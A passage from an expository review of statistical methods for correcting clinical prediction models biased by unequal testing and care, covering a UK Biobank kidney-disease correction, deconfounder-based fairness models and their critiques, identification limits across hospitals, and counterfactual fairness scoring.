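The researchers next choose a reference group that doctors test well and replace the other group's *t*₀ and *t*₁ with the reference group's rates. They leave the chance of falling ill and the speed of progression unchanged. In the notation used earlier, the model's target is

P(diagnosis | features, group, do(tested like the reference group))

This is one kind of path-specific correction, because it blocks the path from group to diagnosis that runs through testing and keeps the path that runs through illness. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues accept that the intervention is not fully defined, but they interpret it as making the health system decide on tests as if the patient belonged to the reference group.

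The target is still the probability of a diagnosis, which is lower than the probability of disease. If doctors miss 20% of cases in the reference group, a perfectly corrected prediction model will miss about the same share in every group.

#### Replacing the labels

For each undiagnosed patient in the under-tested group, the fitted hidden Markov model estimates the probability that they would have been diagnosed by the end of the study if they had been tested like the reference group. This probability is low for someone with a recent negative test and higher for someone at high risk who has gone years without a test. The researchers then draw new labels at random with these probabilities. They keep every existing diagnosis, and they leave the reference group's labels unchanged in case the model is wrong.

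The probabilities need scaling first. Suppose 100 people in an under-tested group of 1,000 have a diagnosis, and the reference group's testing would be expected to produce 150. That 150 allows for the chance that doctors would have missed some of the 100 they actually found. If the diagnosed patients account for 78 of the expected diagnoses, the other 900 people account for 72. Adding 72 new diagnoses to the existing 100 would give 172 instead of 150. Multiplying each of the 900 probabilities by 50/72 brings the expected total back to 150.

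Finally, the researchers train an ordinary logistic regression on the new labels. This model needs only the patient's features at the start, not a history of tests.

### What the simulations found

The main simulation followed 50,000 patients for ten periods, with a fifth of them in the under-tested group. In each period, doctors tested 10% of early cases in the reference group and 5% in the under-tested group. They also tested 2.5% of healthy people in the reference group and 1% in the under-tested group, and 30% of late cases in both. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues ran the simulation 200 times, then repeated it with three changes that broke the method's assumptions or made the data more realistic. They scored the models on new patients tested at the reference group's rates, so the outcomes used for scoring did not depend on the correction.

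The table gives the observed-to-expected ratio in the under-tested group.

| Simulation | Ordinary model | Group deleted | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 1.34 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Tests miss 10% of early and 5% of late cases | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Under-tested group progresses faster | 1.28 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| Some disease already missed at the start | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.01 |

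When the assumptions held, the correction removed almost all of the underestimate. Deleting group membership barely helped. The AUROC within the under-tested group was 0.70 for every model, including one trained on labels unaffected by unequal testing, so the correction changed the level of predicted risk but not the ranking of patients.

Small errors in the test caused much larger errors in the method's estimates. The method estimated that 65% of early cases progressed in each period, when the true figure was 10%. It also estimated that doctors tested 28% of early cases in the under-tested group, when the true figure was 5%. This is probably because the method treats every negative result as proof of health. If a test misses the disease in a patient who is diagnosed at a late stage two periods later, the disease seems to have begun in one period and progressed in the next. Because the estimated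 testing rates are too high, the method underestimates how many cases doctors missed and adds too few diagnoses.

The last simulation is more encouraging, because its predictions were well calibrated even though some of the parameters that describe when people fall ill were badly wrong. A model can therefore be well calibrated when parts of it are wrong, so good calibration is not evidence that every part is right.

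### Kidney disease in UK Biobank

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues then applied the method to chronic kidney disease, which often causes no symptoms until it is advanced. They used 123,460 UK Biobank participants with linked primary care records and no kidney diagnosis at the start. Within five years, 3,524 were diagnosed. After the researchers filled in missing stages, 735 of the diagnoses were early (stages 1 and 2) and 2,789 were late (stages 3 to 5).

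The study divided the five years into six-month periods. A test was negative if the urine albumin-to-creatinine ratio, a measure of protein leaking through the kidneys, was below 3 mg/mmol. A logistic regression estimated each person's chance of a test from seven characteristics instead of a single group variable. For people who were healthy or in the early stage, an odds ratio above 1 in this table means more testing.

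| Characteristic | Odds ratio for a test |
|---|---|
| Diabetes | 10.36 (9.80 to 11.02) |
| Hypertension | 2.78 (2.65 to 2.92) |
| Non-White | 1.49 (1.40 to 1.63) |
| Cardiovascular disease | 1.20 (1.13 to 1.28) |
| Most deprived fifth | 1.11 (1.06 to 1.17) |
| Each year of age | 1.04 (1.04 to 1.04) |
| Female | 0.69 (0.67 to 0.72) |

Diabetes was the strongest predictor of testing. In the fitted equation, a 57-year-old White man with none of the listed conditions had about a 1.4% chance of being tested in six months, and diabetes raised it to about 13%. By the method's estimate, doctors had found 58% of all cases by the end of the five years, and 80% of those in people with diabetes.

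Women were tested less than men with the same recorded characteristics, which agrees with other research on missed kidney disease. Non-White participants and those in the most deprived fifth were tested more. The researchers suggest that doctors had reason to test these two groups because they had other illnesses that the study did not account for. If so, the figures are weak evidence of whether their care met their needs.

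#### Two descriptions of the reference group

The paper describes its reference group as White men outside the most deprived fifth who have diabetes, hypertension and cardiovascular disease. However, its equation 13 sets the terms for all three diseases to zero, which describes people who have none of them. The results fit the text, because the correction raised predicted risk most for people without diabetes, which would be hard to explain if they were the reference group.

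Even the group described in the text is not the one doctors tested most. By the study's estimates, non-White men in the most deprived fifth with the same three diseases had about 1.65 times that group's odds of a test. The intervention would reduce testing for these men, which contradicts the assumption that everyone with a diagnosis would keep that diagnosis. This can affect only a small number of participants, and the researchers note that the intervention could leave ethnicity and deprivation unchanged.

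#### How the predictions changed

The next table gives observed-to-expected ratios for three models. The "observed" diagnoses include those the method added, so the ratios measure agreement with the reconstruction, not with confirmed disease.

| Participants | Ordinary model | Sex, ethnicity and deprivation deleted | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without diabetes | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.01 |
| With diabetes | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.01 |
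| Women | 1.52 | 1.66 | 1.00 |
| Men | 1.51 | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| Non-White | 1.30 | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| White | 1.53 | 1.51 | 1.01 |

If the reconstruction is right, the ordinary model underestimated the risk for people without diabetes by about a third. It underestimated men's and women's risk almost equally, even though women were tested less, because the gap in testing between people with and without diabetes was much larger. Removing sex, ethnicity and deprivation from the model made the underestimate worse for women and for non-White participants, whose estimated risk of kidney disease was higher.

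The correction also reduced the apparent importance of diabetes. Diabetes doubled the odds of a kidney diagnosis in the ordinary model but raised them by about 48% in the corrected model. Some of the extra risk in the records came from more frequent testing. The AUROC was 0.73 for all three models.

Negative tests are a weak point of the method. The researchers point out that a low filtration rate, measured by a blood test, can justify a diagnosis on its own. A person can therefore have stage 3 kidney disease and a normal urine result, which the method would count as proof of healthy kidneys. False negatives were the most harmful kind of error in the simulations.

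### Faster progression or rarer testing?

In the example at the start of this section, doctors tested 5% of early cases in each period while 10% progressed, and they found 34% of cases early. They would also find 34% early if they tested 10% and 21% progressed. Someone who knows only the stage at diagnosis cannot tell whether the group needs more tests, as in the first situation, or has more aggressive disease, as in the second.

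The two situations differ in how long cases stay in the early stage, but the records do not show when the disease began. Negative tests narrow the possible dates, though they are rarest in the group that doctors seldom test. Follow-up also ends at diagnosis, so the data never include the same patient's progression from the early stage to the late one.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the disease progresses equally fast in everyone. Then any difference in stage at diagnosis that the rest of the model does not explain must come from testing. In the third simulation, this assumption was false. In each period, 13% of early cases progressed in the under-tested group, compared with 10% in the reference group. The method estimated a common progression rate of 11.2% and a testing rate of 4.3% for early cases in the under-tested group, below the true 5%. It therefore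 added too many missed diagnoses, and the corrected model overestimated the group's risk.

The assumption is doubtful for kidney disease. *Multi-state Models For Modeling Disease Histories Based On Longitudinal Data* (2025) examined 142,667 UK Biobank participants and found that the risk of progression was highest in people whose kidney disease began early in life, and that it rose further with age. If the groups being compared differ in age of onset, their disease will probably progress at different speeds too.

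The kidney study also required assuming that doctors test people with early disease as often as healthy people. Without this assumption, the estimates of progression and testing became so closely linked that the fitting procedure failed. The assumption is plausible for a disease without early symptoms, but the results depend on it. If doctors tested early cases twice as often, progression from early to late disease would have to take about two years, instead of the estimated four, to give the same share of early diagnoses. The researchers report that the four-year estimate agrees with published studies, which is a useful check from outside the records.

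Chiang and colleagues can let the rate of progression differ between groups because they measure the same patients repeatedly after care has begun. However, their estimates describe progression under care and do not measure how fast the disease advanced before the first visit, when diagnoses are missed.

Cancer researchers have a similar problem with screening. A screening test may find few cancers because they spend little time in a detectable stage or because the test misses many of them. *A general two-stage progressive model of cancer natural history to project downstaging* (2023) reports that the numbers of diagnosed cancers are not enough to establish how fast cancers progress, so the study had to assume values for how long they remain undetected.

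*Modelling multi-cancer screening data to infer on natural history of disease* (Soares, Lange and colleagues, 2026) simulated trials with 140,000 people and three rounds of screening for 18 types of cancer, to test how much a large trial could reveal. For each type, it fixed the average undetected time at a series of values, refitted the rest of the model and checked whether the fit became worse. In a typical dataset, the fit hardly changed for 8 of the 18 types, so very different durations explained the data about equally well. For 11 types, the range of plausible durations was more than two years wide.

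A model that let different cancers share information did better. With early and late stages, 12 to 16 cancer types met all the researchers' criteria at least partly, compared with 3 to 9 when they estimated each type separately. Soares and colleagues also tried supplying deliberately wrong outside estimates of the durations. This made the fitting more stable and the results look more precise, but it moved the estimated duration of each stage towards the wrong values.

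## Can the data separate differences in patients from differences in care?

Researchers cannot tell from stage at diagnosis whether patients were tested less often or had faster-progressing disease without making outside assumptions. Many other entries in clinical records mix illness with care in the same way. Some researchers have treated the unrecorded influence as a latent variable and tried to infer it from patterns in the recorded entries.

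### Substitute confounders

*The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (Wang and Blei, 2018) introduced the deconfounder, the best-known method of this kind. It applies to studies of many causes at once, such as all the drugs and procedures patients received. A hidden factor that affects several of these causes, such as a doctor's treatment preferences, changes how often they occur together.

Suppose half the patients have an active doctor, who gives each of three treatments to 80% of patients, and half have a cautious doctor, who gives each to 20%. Nobody recorded which doctor a patient had. Each treatment reaches 50% of all patients, so if the treatments were unrelated, 25% of patients would receive any given pair. In fact 34% do, which reveals a shared influence. The treatments can also be used to infer which doctor a patient had, since a patient who received all three has a 98% chance of having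 the active one.

The method has three steps:

1. Fit a factor model, in which the causes are independent of one another once a hidden factor *z* is known: P(all causes | *z*) = Π P(cause *j* | *z*).
2. Estimate each patient's *z* from the causes on record. This estimate is the substitute confounder.
3. Adjust for the substitute confounder when estimating how the causes affect the outcome.

Researchers can check the factor model by testing how well it predicts treatments they have held back, but they have no way to test the other main assumption, that the records contain every confounder that affects only one treatment. For example, a kidney problem that rules out a single drug and also shortens life could not be detected from the way treatments occur together.

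The inferred factor also has no label. The same treatment patterns would arise if half the patients were severely ill and half mildly ill, and every doctor treated the severe cases more. Someone testing whether a drug works can adjust for the factor without knowing what it is, but a developer who wants to remove unequal care from a model has to know whether it reflects care or severity, because the model should keep the effect of severity.

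### PriMeD and FLMD

Two early clinical models applied the deconfounder to fairness. *Mitigating Health Disparities in EHR via Deconfounder* (Liu, Li and Yu, 2022) presented one of them, PriMeD, the Parity Medical Deconfounder. Its first stage is a conditional variational autoencoder, similar to the network that Pfohl and colleagues used. The autoencoder compresses each patient's clinical features into a few hidden numbers, which serve as the substitute confounder. It also receives protected attributes such as insurance, ethnicity and sex, so the hidden numbers should hold information other than group membership.

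Patients from rare groups get more weight in training. The weight is 1 divided by the product of the frequencies of the patient's attributes, so a patient whose insurance type, ethnicity and sex have frequencies of 20%, 10% and 50% has a weight of 100. In the second stage, another network predicts the outcome from the features, the attributes and the hidden numbers.

The same researchers, Liu, Li and Yu, extended the idea to repeated hospital visits in *A Counterfactual Fair Model for Longitudinal Electronic Health Records via Deconfounder* (2023). Their model, the Fair Longitudinal Medical Deconfounder (FLMD), infers a new hidden factor for each visit and carries information forward from earlier ones. They also added a penalty based on counterfactual fairness, swapping a patient's race or sex during training and requiring the model to predict the same recorded outcome from the altered record.

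They tested both models on MIMIC-III, which covers 46,520 patients, and on an American surgical register with 96,441 hip replacements and 156,292 knee replacements. They measured unfairness as the difference in AUROC between two groups. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for an ordinary neural network and the second for the corrected model.

| Model, task and groups compared | AUROC | Gap between groups |
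|---|---|---|
| PriMeD, death, public and private insurance | 0.698 and 0.701 | 0.0157 and 0.0112 |
| PriMeD, death, white and non-white | 0.698 and 0.701 | 0.0180 and 0.0147 |
| PriMeD, long stay after hip replacement, white and non-white | 0.740 and 0.746 | 0.0087 and 0.0072 |
| FLMD, long stay after hip replacement, white and non-white | 0.724 and 0.725 | 0.0015 and 0.0013 |
| FLMD, readmission after knee replacement, white and non-white | 0.661 and 0.662 | 0.0018 and 0.0016 |

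The corrected models were slightly more accurate and slightly more equal than the ordinary ones. Fairness corrections often reduce accuracy, and most of the other fairness methods in the PriMeD comparison lowered the AUROC. But the corrected models' gains are very small, and the published tables give no confidence intervals. FLMD's test set had about 9,600 hip patients. With that many patients, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.005 for an AUROC near 0.72, so a gap of 0.0015 cannot be distinguished from zero.

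The two ordinary networks also had different racial gaps before any correction. For long stays after hip replacement, the gap was 0.0087 in one paper and 0.0015 in the other. The choice of ordinary model and features apparently mattered more than either correction.

Neither model targets unequal care, which is a more basic problem. PriMeD does not cover cases where the hidden confounder is associated with the protected attributes, and this excludes a level of care that depends on a patient's group. On MIMIC-III, FLMD predicts which of 157 common procedures a patient will have. If doctors gave one group too few procedures, a model could predict the procedures given with equal accuracy in both groups and still score as perfectly fair.

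The FLMD researchers tested whether the method could find a hidden confounder. They withheld patients' financial dependency from the model and altered the features and outcomes so that they depended more strongly on it. The inferred factor predicted the withheld variable better when they gave it more numbers to work with. This shows that the method can detect a factor that strongly affects the features, but not that it can tell poor care from poor health when both affect the same entries.

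### Objections to the deconfounder

Statisticians had disputed the theory behind PriMeD before it appeared. In *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, D'Amour (2019) constructed a simple linear example in which effects with the opposite sign, or nearly twice as large, fit the data as well as the true effects of the causes. Adding more causes did not narrow the range of effects that fit the data.

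D'Amour also proved that if there is any confounding, knowing exactly how the hidden factor relates to the causes is not enough to estimate the causes' effects without assumptions about the mathematical form of the outcome. More causes help to reveal the hidden factor but create a problem with positivity. If a patient's treatments show for certain that the doctor was active, the data contain no patients who received the same treatments from a cautious doctor, so researchers cannot compare the two.

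*Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) describes a case with two treatments, each given to half the patients independently of the other. Patients who get exactly one would have the same poor outcome whatever doctors did, and those who get both or neither would have a good one. Because the treatments are unrelated, a factor model finds no common factor behind them, yet the combination of treatments is completely confounded with prognosis.

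Wang and Blei (2020), in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, replied that the counterexamples violate the method's assumptions, which they restated more precisely. A single hidden variable must account for all the dependence among the causes, and adjusting for it and the recorded characteristics must remove the confounding. The causes must also determine the variable's value exactly. They argued that the confounder is "effectively observed" under these conditions. They added that the method cannot be applied automatically and that researchers must still try to measure confounders.

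In an update, Ogburn and colleagues agreed that the restated assumptions are enough to control confounding. But they objected that the original theorems fail under these assumptions, because the theorems use the average outcome for combinations of treatments and the hidden factor that can never occur. Wang and Blei had acknowledged this lack of overlap and said that the theorems rest on further technical assumptions. The two sides therefore partly agreed on when the method removes confounding, but not on whether it can then estimate the effects.

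Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2020), in *Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models*, proved that the causes can determine the hidden factor exactly only if it affects an unlimited number of them. In that case, ordinary regression on all the causes also approaches the right answer. When they repeated all six simulation designs from the deconfounder papers, neither the deconfounder nor ordinary regression was reliably better. In the original case study of film revenue, the deconfounder estimated that brief cameos by the comics writer Stan Lee multiplied a film's revenue by about nine. Adjusting for budget, an obvious confounder that the method should have captured, gave more reasonable results.

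Grimmer and colleagues also point out that a substitute confounder is calculated from the causes, so it contains no information that the causes lack. The same applies to PriMeD, whose hidden numbers come from the features and attributes that the second network already receives. These numbers may help that network to learn, but they cannot add information that the hospital never recorded.

Clinical records also violate the factor model's assumption that causes do not affect one another, because a diagnosis leads to a test, which leads to a drug. In a reply to critics, also titled *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, Wang and Blei (2019) advised against using the deconfounder when causes depend on one another, as in a time series. FLMD relies on a later extension intended for that setting.

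Autoencoders can also give wrong estimates when they assume the wrong distribution for a hidden confounder. Rissanen and Marttinen (2021), in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, tested a related autoencoder on simulated data with known effects. The model assumed that the hidden confounder was normally distributed. When the true confounder had only two values, the estimated effect did not converge to the true effect, however much data they used. PriMeD and FLMD also assume that the hidden factor is normally distributed.

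Research on substitute confounders continues, with more modest aims. Raykov, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders*, favour simple factors that many causes share, because a flexible model can encode each patient's treatments so completely that no comparable patients remain. In Alzheimer's disease data that included results from invasive spinal-fluid tests, their scores recovered much of the adjustment those results would provide. They agree that having many causes does not remove the need for further assumptions.

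### Tests that nobody ordered

The debate about the deconfounder concerned one family of methods. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, asked whether any analysis of ordinary records can separate patients' physiology from the care they received. Their causal graph has these arrows:

- hospital → true illness
- true illness → decision to order a test ← hospital
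- true illness → test value, which exists only if somebody ordered the test
- true illness → outcome

The analyst can't observe true illness directly, only a summary of the record, such as a risk score or a neural network's output, which reflects both the illness and the decisions about what to measure. The question is whether the graph also needs an arrow from hospital to outcome. Without it, equally ill patients have the same risk at every hospital.

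Unlike a lost test result, an untested patient's lactate level was never recorded in the first place. If doctors order the test because they suspect the level is high, the tested patients do not represent the others. Suppose doctors measure lactate in 200 of 1,000 patients and find it high in 100. If the decision to test can depend on lactate in any way, anywhere from almost none to almost all of the 800 untested patients could have high lactate, so the share among all patients could be anywhere from about 10% to 90%.

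The correction for missing tests by Chang and Wiens avoids this problem only by assuming that no unrecorded factor affects both testing and illness.

The same gap prevents researchers from dividing a test's predictive value into a part due to the result and a part due to the decision to order it. Shahin and colleagues constructed two populations that match on everything recorded. In one, the lactate level and the order together carry 0.247 bits of information about the outcome; in the other, they carry 0.556 bits.

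Analysts often fill in missing test results with a code such as −1. The lactate column then also records who was tested. If doctors order lactate mainly when they suspect sepsis, the column will help predict death even if the measured values add nothing. Filling the gaps with estimated values does not solve the problem, because how much the column reflects testing then depends on the estimation rule the analyst chose. Either approach can be reasonable for prediction, where the source of the information may not matter.

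### Two hospitals, two explanations

Comparing hospitals does not separate differences in patients from differences in care, even though biology should be the same everywhere while medical practice differs. Shahin and colleagues show why with an example, using figures they chose for easy arithmetic. Sepsis affects 30% of patients at one hospital and 70% at another. A risk flag based on the records is wrong for 10% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without. At both hospitals, 80% of patients with sepsis die within 30 days, compared with 20% of the others. The table applies these rates to 1,000 patients at each hospital.

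| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 300 | 700 |
| Flagged, with sepsis | 270 | 630 |
| Flagged, without sepsis | 70 | 30 |
| Deaths among flagged patients | 230 of 340 (67.6%) | 510 of 660 (77.3%) |
| Deaths among unflagged patients | 150 of 660 (22.7%) | 110 of 340 (32.4%) |

Flagged patients are 9.6 percentage points more likely to die at the second hospital, although the biology and the care are identical. The reason is that 95.5% of flagged patients there have sepsis, compared with 79.4% at the first hospital. In general,

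gap = (mortality with sepsis − mortality without) × difference in the share of flagged patients who have sepsis

Here the gap is 60 × 0.16, or 9.6 points. It disappears only if sepsis does not affect mortality, if sepsis is equally common at both hospitals, or if a flag (or its absence) shows for certain whether a patient has sepsis.

An analyst who sees only flags and deaths could instead explain them by assuming that the flag is always right and the second hospital gives worse care.

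| | Different patients | Different care |
|---|---|---|
| Share with sepsis | 30% and 70% | 34% and 66% |
| Error rate of the flag | 10% | 0% |
| Mortality with sepsis | 80% and 80% | 67.6% and 77.3% |
| Mortality without sepsis | 20% and 20% | 22.7% and 32.4% |
| Effect of moving a patient with sepsis to the second hospital | None | 9.6 points more likely to die |

The two explanations predict exactly the same number of deaths among flagged patients, and also among unflagged patients. About 340 flagged patients from each hospital would usually be enough to detect the gap, but even millions would not be enough to tell which explanation is right. This is a failure of identification. Shahin and colleagues prove that, for diseases with any finite number of states, both kinds of explanation fit the gap produced by almost all combinations of rates.

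The arithmetic would be the same for two groups of patients in one hospital. The two explanations would then be that the second group is sicker than its records suggest or that doctors treat it worse.

The result is compatible with the proof by Chiang and colleagues that their heart-failure model is identified, because that proof assumes limits on how severity develops and affects measurements. Shahin and colleagues allow the hidden illness to take any form, so their result applies when researchers are unwilling to assume such limits.

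### What agreement between hospitals can show

If patients with the same flag have different outcomes at two hospitals, at least one of three assumptions is false:

- equally ill patients have the same risk at both hospitals
- patients with the same flag have the same mix of true illness at both hospitals
- neither the flag nor the decision to order a test affects the outcome in any other way

The comparison does not show which one failed. The second failed in the sepsis example, but the first would have failed under the alternative explanation.

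Agreement does not prove that care is equal either. Suppose the flagged patients are an equal mix of two kinds that the records cannot distinguish. At hospital A, 70% of each kind die, while at hospital B, 60% of one kind and 80% of the other die. The death rate among flagged patients is 70% at both hospitals, although they treat the same patients differently. This exact cancellation would be a coincidence, so repeated agreement across many hospitals and tests supports the three assumptions taken together. External validation can therefore show that a model works in a new hospital without showing that it has learned biology.

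Analysts can still calculate how large a gap the difference in patients could explain. Let ε be the flag's error rate, which this calculation assumes is the same for patients with and without sepsis and at both hospitals. Then

share with sepsis = (share flagged − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

If the flag were wrong 5% of the time, 32.2% of patients in one group and 67.8% in the other would have sepsis. Among flagged patients, the shares would be 90.0% and 97.6%. Identical care could then produce a gap of at most about 7.5 points, even if everybody with sepsis died and everybody else survived. The limit is 2.9 points if the flag is wrong 2% of the time and 16.0 points if it is wrong 10% of the time. Identical care could explain the observed gap of 9.6 points only if the flag were wrong at least 6.3% of the time.

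Including the unflagged patients makes the test stricter, because identical care then fits all four mortality rates only if the error rate is exactly 10%. The records alone are not enough to confirm that rate, since the other explanation fits them with an error rate of zero. A study could measure the rate by comparing the flag with expert diagnoses. A result clearly different from 10% would be evidence against identical care, provided the calculation's assumptions about errors hold.

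### What would settle the question

The most direct remedy is a test that every patient receives. Many hospitals take a complete blood count at nearly every admission, so whether a patient has a result does not depend on a doctor's suspicion. If such a test measured everything about the illness that matters for the outcome, and worked the same way everywhere, analysts could compare patients with the same result, but few diseases have a test that good. With an exact sepsis test, analysts in the example would find rates of 30% and 70%, a 10% error in the flag, and identical mortality at each level of illness.

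Two imperfect tests can also be enough if each has the same error rates at both hospitals, their errors are independent, and the disease is more common at one hospital than at the other. The difference in patients that caused the ambiguity then helps to resolve it. Suppose the flag and a second test each have a 10% error rate. Both will be positive for 25% of patients at the first hospital and 57% at the second. If the flag were always right, the second test would have to detect 74% of sepsis cases at the first hospital (25 of 34) and 86% at the second (57 of 66). That contradicts the assumption that the second test works equally well at both hospitals, which rules out the explanation that the flag is always right.

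This approach resembles proximal inference, which also uses one imperfect measure to correct another. The approach's assumptions are about how tests work, so laboratory studies can support them. Some familiar measures would fail, such as two severity scores calculated from the same vital signs, because they tend to be wrong together.

A third option is to change who gets tested. Hospitals could randomise some decisions to order a test, or introduce a new testing rule in different wards at different times. Either would provide results for patients doctors would not normally test. Shahin and colleagues recommend such experiments but do not prove what the experiments would identify.

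Doctors also know some of what the records omit. In *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect of mechanical ventilation in three intensive-care databases. After they adjusted for age, sex, severity scores and physiological measurements, ventilation appeared to increase deaths among the patients who received it. Specialists would firmly reject that conclusion, so the records almost certainly lack an important confounder.

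The researchers propose showing a doctor two patients, one ventilated and one not, and asking why the decisions differed. This works best when the ventilated patient looks no sicker on any recorded measure, because the doctor then has to give another reason, such as visible difficulty in breathing. So far they have tested the idea on partly simulated data, using clinical notes in place of doctors' knowledge. The method may work less well for unequal care, because doctors may not be aware that they treat two groups differently.

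### Tests that lead to treatment

Shahin and colleagues show mathematically, without using patient data, that records cannot definitively establish whether care differs between hospitals. Their results do not rule out useful limits on how much it differs. They also assume that a given illness produces the same distribution of record summaries at every hospital. If it does not, separating differences in patients from differences in care is even harder.

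A more restrictive assumption is that ordering a test does not itself change the outcome. The assumption fails when patients die before anybody can take a blood sample, because a missing test then indicates death. Analysts can avoid this problem by counting only deaths after the period in which doctors would have tested.

No such adjustment works when a test result leads to treatment that changes the patient's outcome. A high creatinine reading may prompt dialysis, and a missed case of sepsis may go without antibiotics. The graph must then include an arrow from testing to outcome, which the main proof excludes. The remedy based on two imperfect tests also fails, because it requires the tests to be unrelated to the outcome once the true illness is known. If a false negative delays treatment, a patient with sepsis and a negative result is more likely to die than an equally ill patient with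 a positive one. Shahin and colleagues acknowledge that the problem takes a different form in this case, but they do not solve it. This case is the usual one in medicine, because doctors order most tests to decide on treatment.

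## Do the corrected models treat groups more fairly?

Researchers usually judge a model's fairness by comparing its predictions for two groups. Most comparisons use one of three measures:

- equal selection rates, or demographic parity: the model flags the same share of each group
- equal error rates, or equalised odds: the model flags the same share of patients who have the outcome in each group, and the same share of those who do not
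- calibration within groups: predicted risks match observed frequencies in every group

Error rates and calibration depend on the outcome, so unequal care can distort both. In the two-group example, suppose a rule flags every severe case and no mild ones. Half of each group is severely ill, so the rule treats the groups identically. The table shows the rule scored in three ways, with group A's figure first.

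| Measure | Recorded deaths | Deaths among untreated patients only | Deaths if nobody received care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 50% and 50% | 12.5% and 31% | 50% and 50% |
| Patients who died, flagged | 72% and 75% | 36% and 64% | 80% and 80% |
| Patients who survived, flagged | 46% and 44% | 9% and 23% | 40% and 40% |
| Deaths among flagged patients | 22% and 28% | 40% and 40% | 40% and 40% |

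When judged by recorded deaths, the rule has different error rates in the two groups, and flagged patients in group B seem to be at higher risk than those in group A. Both differences arise because care saved more of group A's severe cases. Calibration is also misleading, because a model that correctly predicts the risk without care has an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.61 in group A and 0.75 in group B, while a model that reproduces the hospital's unequal care has a ratio of 1 in both.

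Missed tests cause larger errors. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 people, each had 200 ill members, but doctors diagnosed 160 in the well-tested group and 100 in the undertested group. A perfect model would flag all 200 in each. Judged by the records, it would appear to raise false alarms for 4.8% of the people recorded as healthy in the well-tested group (40 of 840) and 11.1% in the undertested group (100 of 900). A developer could close this gap only by missing ill people in the undertested group or by flagging healthy people in the well-tested group.

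Selection rates can be calculated without the outcome, but someone still has to judge whether a difference between them is justified. Illness is recorded in 16% of one group and 10% of the other, undertested group, which would appear to justify flagging fewer people in the undertested group. Requiring equal selection rates would correct that mistake, but it would do harm where one group really is sicker.

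### Scoring against counterfactual outcomes

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) proposes scoring models against the outcomes people would have had under a baseline decision, usually no treatment. In its example, a model predicts which pupils will fail an exam without a tutor. Tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and every tutored boy passes. Even a perfect model will seem to raise more false alarms for boys, because some of the boys it flagged passed with a tutor's help.

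Nobody observes the untreated outcome of a treated person, so the researchers use the corrected outcomes from the doubly robust method described earlier. Then

counterfactual sensitivity = sum of corrected outcomes among flagged people / sum among everybody

In group A, with 1,000 patients, this is 200/250, or 80%. Estimating it requires the same assumptions as estimating counterfactual risk, including no unmeasured confounding. Scoring the model only on untreated patients is simpler but can mislead badly. In the table, group A's sensitivity then appears to be 36%, because few of its severe cases went untreated.

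### When both kinds of parity can hold

Three theorems in the same paper state when equality on recorded outcomes implies equality on counterfactual ones. The simplest concerns how common the outcome is in each group. If treatment can only help,

recorded rate = rate without treatment − share of people whom treatment spared the outcome

Two groups can therefore have both equal recorded mortality and equal mortality without care only if treatment saved the same share of patients in each. In the two-group example, care prevented 97.5 deaths per 1,000 patients in group A and 62.5 in group B. The groups would have had equal mortality without care, so their recorded mortality differs.

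The other theorems set similar conditions for error rates and for precision, the share of flagged people who have the outcome. The conditions hold if, among other things, people at the same underlying risk are equally likely to be treated in both groups and the outcome under treatment is equally common in both. Otherwise, several unrelated quantities would have to cancel exactly, and Coston and colleagues see no reason to expect that. The theorems still hold when the records omit a confounder, but the estimates of counterfactual error rates are not valid in that case.

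A simulation of 100,000 people shows the practical danger. Treatment cut everyone's risk by 90%, but 71% of one group received it and only 40% of the other. The researchers started with a model whose counterfactual error rates were equal between the groups, then used a standard method to adjust its scores until the error rates on recorded outcomes matched. The table shows the average of 1 minus the predicted risk among people who had the outcome, so lower is better.

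| Outcome used for scoring | Group | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | More often treated | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Recorded | Less often treated | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Without treatment | More often treated | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Without treatment | Less often treated | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The adjustment removed a gap of 0.02 on recorded outcomes but created a gap of 0.06 on the outcomes that matter for deciding whom to treat. It made predictions worse for both groups, especially the one that already received less treatment. Reweighing, the correction that Park and colleagues applied to the Medicaid records, had a similar effect. The groups started with equal untreated risk, but reweighing the data to equalise their recorded rates made their untreated rates unequal.

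### A test on child welfare calls

The paper's real data concern child welfare, not medicine. They cover more than 30,000 calls to a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide whether to investigate a family. The outcome was another call about the same child within six months, and the baseline decision was not to investigate.

When the researchers compared predictions with recorded outcomes, the ordinary model looked better than the counterfactual one, which seemed poorly calibrated by race. Staff investigated more of the calls about Black children, which lowered the recorded risk for that group. When the researchers instead compared predictions with estimates of what would have happened without an investigation, the counterfactual model was well calibrated for Black and white children, and the ordinary model underestimated the risk for both.

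This comparison partly favours the counterfactual model, because its own predictions help produce the corrected outcomes. For an investigated family, the corrected outcome is that model's prediction. The model's errors for families who were not investigated can offset this advantage, but only if the records contain everything that influenced both the staff's decisions and the outcome.

The researchers therefore ran a check that did not rely on those estimates, using cases in which social workers eventually removed the child from home. These should be among the most serious cases. If staff used each model to choose half of all calls for investigation, the ordinary model would miss nearly 50% of these cases and the counterfactual model would miss 27%. This is good evidence that the correction improved the ranking of risk, but weaker evidence that it made the model fairer, since social workers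 may also treat Black and white families differently when they decide on removal.

The researchers did not try the fairness adjustments on these data, because recorded outcomes and error rates were already balanced by race. The harm from equalising recorded error rates has therefore appeared only in simulation.

### Unequal performance without unfairness

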